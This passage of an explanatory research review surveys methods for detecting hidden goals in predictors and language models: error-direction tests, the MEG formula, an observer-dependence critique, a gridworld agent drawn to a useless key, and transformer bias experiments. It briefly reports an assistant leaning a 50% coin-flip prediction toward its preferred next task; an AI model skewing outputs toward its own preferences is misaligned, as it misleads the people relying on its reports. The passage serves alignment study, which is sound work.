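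In ordinary text, the true probabilities are unknown because each document records only one continuation. But researchers can compare the average reward of the recorded words over many documents with the average that the model's probabilities imply. This is much harder for out-of-distribution inputs, which may have no recorded continuation.

porby suggests using a base model as a substitute for the truth when testing a fine-tuned model. The comparison could show what fine-tuning added, but it assumes that the base model has no goal, so it can't test the original claim about predictors.

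Another proposed test has the model write whole texts and checks whether they reach some outcome more often than real texts do. porby considers it most useful for detecting a model that steers toward predictable text. But a model stuck repeating itself would also produce predictable text, so a positive result alone would not establish steering.

All of these tests require a list of possible goals, and nobody can check every goal. porby therefore also suggests training a separate network to recognise goals from a model's output probabilities. Its training examples would come from predictors that researchers had instructed to pursue known goals. porby notes that this detector might recognise only goals like those in its training examples.

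Even if a model's errors clearly lean toward one outcome, that doesn't prove the model has a goal. On record-breaking days, the AI weather models' errors would lean toward lower power sales, but their training explains this better than a goal does.

### A formula for goal-directed behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, approach the problem from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well two assumptions predict a system's actions. One is that the system seeks a given goal with some level of skill, and the other is that it acts at random:

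MEG = max over π′ of E[Σ (ln π′(action | situation) − ln(1/number of possible actions))]

E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the sum covers its decisions. Each π′ describes how a goal-seeker of a certain skill would act if its behaviour were otherwise as random as possible. The maximum is taken over skill levels, which gives the one that best fits the system's behaviour.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting goal-seeker also does so 80% of the time, so the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50. Random movement gives ln(0.5) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese or always avoided it would score 0.69, because the cheese's location would fully predict its moves in either case.

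Multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for outcomes it can't affect. If researchers don't know the goal, they can search a class of possible rewards for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both the known-goal and unknown-goal versions in a small simulated world with a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell. When they enlarged the target area, the score for reaching it also fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of a goal.

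The measure was not designed for prediction errors and can give a predictor a positive score for a goal when the predictor is only being accurate. Suppose 90% of real weather reports for a place announce rain, and so do 90% of the reports a language model writes for it. If readers buy umbrellas whenever a report announces rain, the model scores 0.37 for the goal of selling umbrellas, even though it predicts the reports perfectly.

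One could correct this by comparing the goal-seeker with the true probabilities instead of with random choice. The accurate model would then score zero, while a model that predicted rain 97% of the time would score about 0.04. This new measure would need its own tests.

MacDermott and colleagues describe other limits of the score. Calculating it requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, so records alone aren't enough. The score also depends on which outcomes are chosen. Given a flexible enough class of rewards, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would reveal little. Finally, the score covers only the situations the system meets, so it may change completely on unfamiliar inputs.

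### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective and that each shows only how well a researcher's formal model fits a system. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the score depends on which of these goals the researcher includes in the model. With a second mouse, each one's best choice may depend on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

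They think looking inside the system may not help either, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another network to tell from the parameters which task each had learned, but it did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, since raw parameters are hard to interpret and a network's activity while it runs may reveal more.

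The objection is stronger against a general score for goal-directedness than against a test of one named outcome. Whether a forecaster's errors raise power sales is a factual question, even if people disagree about what it means to want to sell power. But the objection limits what negative results can show. A researcher who finds that the errors favour none of ten outcomes has learned little about an eleventh. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They suggest watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

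### Errors that lead to a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of a language model agent's errors. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to move through small grids to a goal square. They could calculate the best moves exactly, so they knew which moves were errors.

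In some grids, the agent needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal, and it always succeeded. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In grids with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of attempts.

A wrong move chosen at random would also lead toward the key perhaps half the time. About 97% of the agent's moves in the grids without a door were optimal, so the 75% figure is based on few errors. Still, a search for goal-directed bias should look for patterns like this one, where the errors favour an outcome that the task doesn't reward. The most likely explanation is a learned association, since people who describe a key in a game usually intend the player to collect it.

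The agent also made more errors on larger grids and on grids with more walls, although its task stayed the same. Arghal and colleagues warn that a lack of ability can therefore look like a lack of a goal. They trained small networks to read GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. Such a map could help distinguish an agent that has lost track of the goal from one that is heading somewhere else. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that behaviour reveals less about an agent's goals when the agent's picture of the world is wrong or its circumstances change, as happens on out-of-distribution inputs.

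### Tests on pure predictors

porby proposed the tests of output probabilities without having run them, MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure only on simple simulated agents, and GPT-OSS-20B is not a pure predictor. Two other experiments come closer to testing one.

The first is the coin flip that decided Claude's next task. It is a small version of porby's comparison with the truth, because the correct probability was known to be 50% and the researchers had named the preferred tasks in advance. They also swapped the sides of the coin, so a simple preference for the word "heads" would have cancelled out. Only the assistant showed a clear lean.

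The second is an experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 paths of a simple program moving step by step toward its goal, the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. They trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters only to predict the next step, then ran each one for 2,048 steps on its own predictions from 4,096 starting points.

If a transformer had learned to move toward the wrong place, its walks would have ended around a point away from the bottom, which would have counted as bias. Larger transformers had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster. Their remaining errors were mostly scatter around the bottom. Each transformer always took the step to which it assigned the highest probability, so this scatter came from the different starting points and not from random choices. The experiment could reveal only a tendency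 to move toward some other place in the bowl, because the transformers' predictions affected only the position in the bowl.
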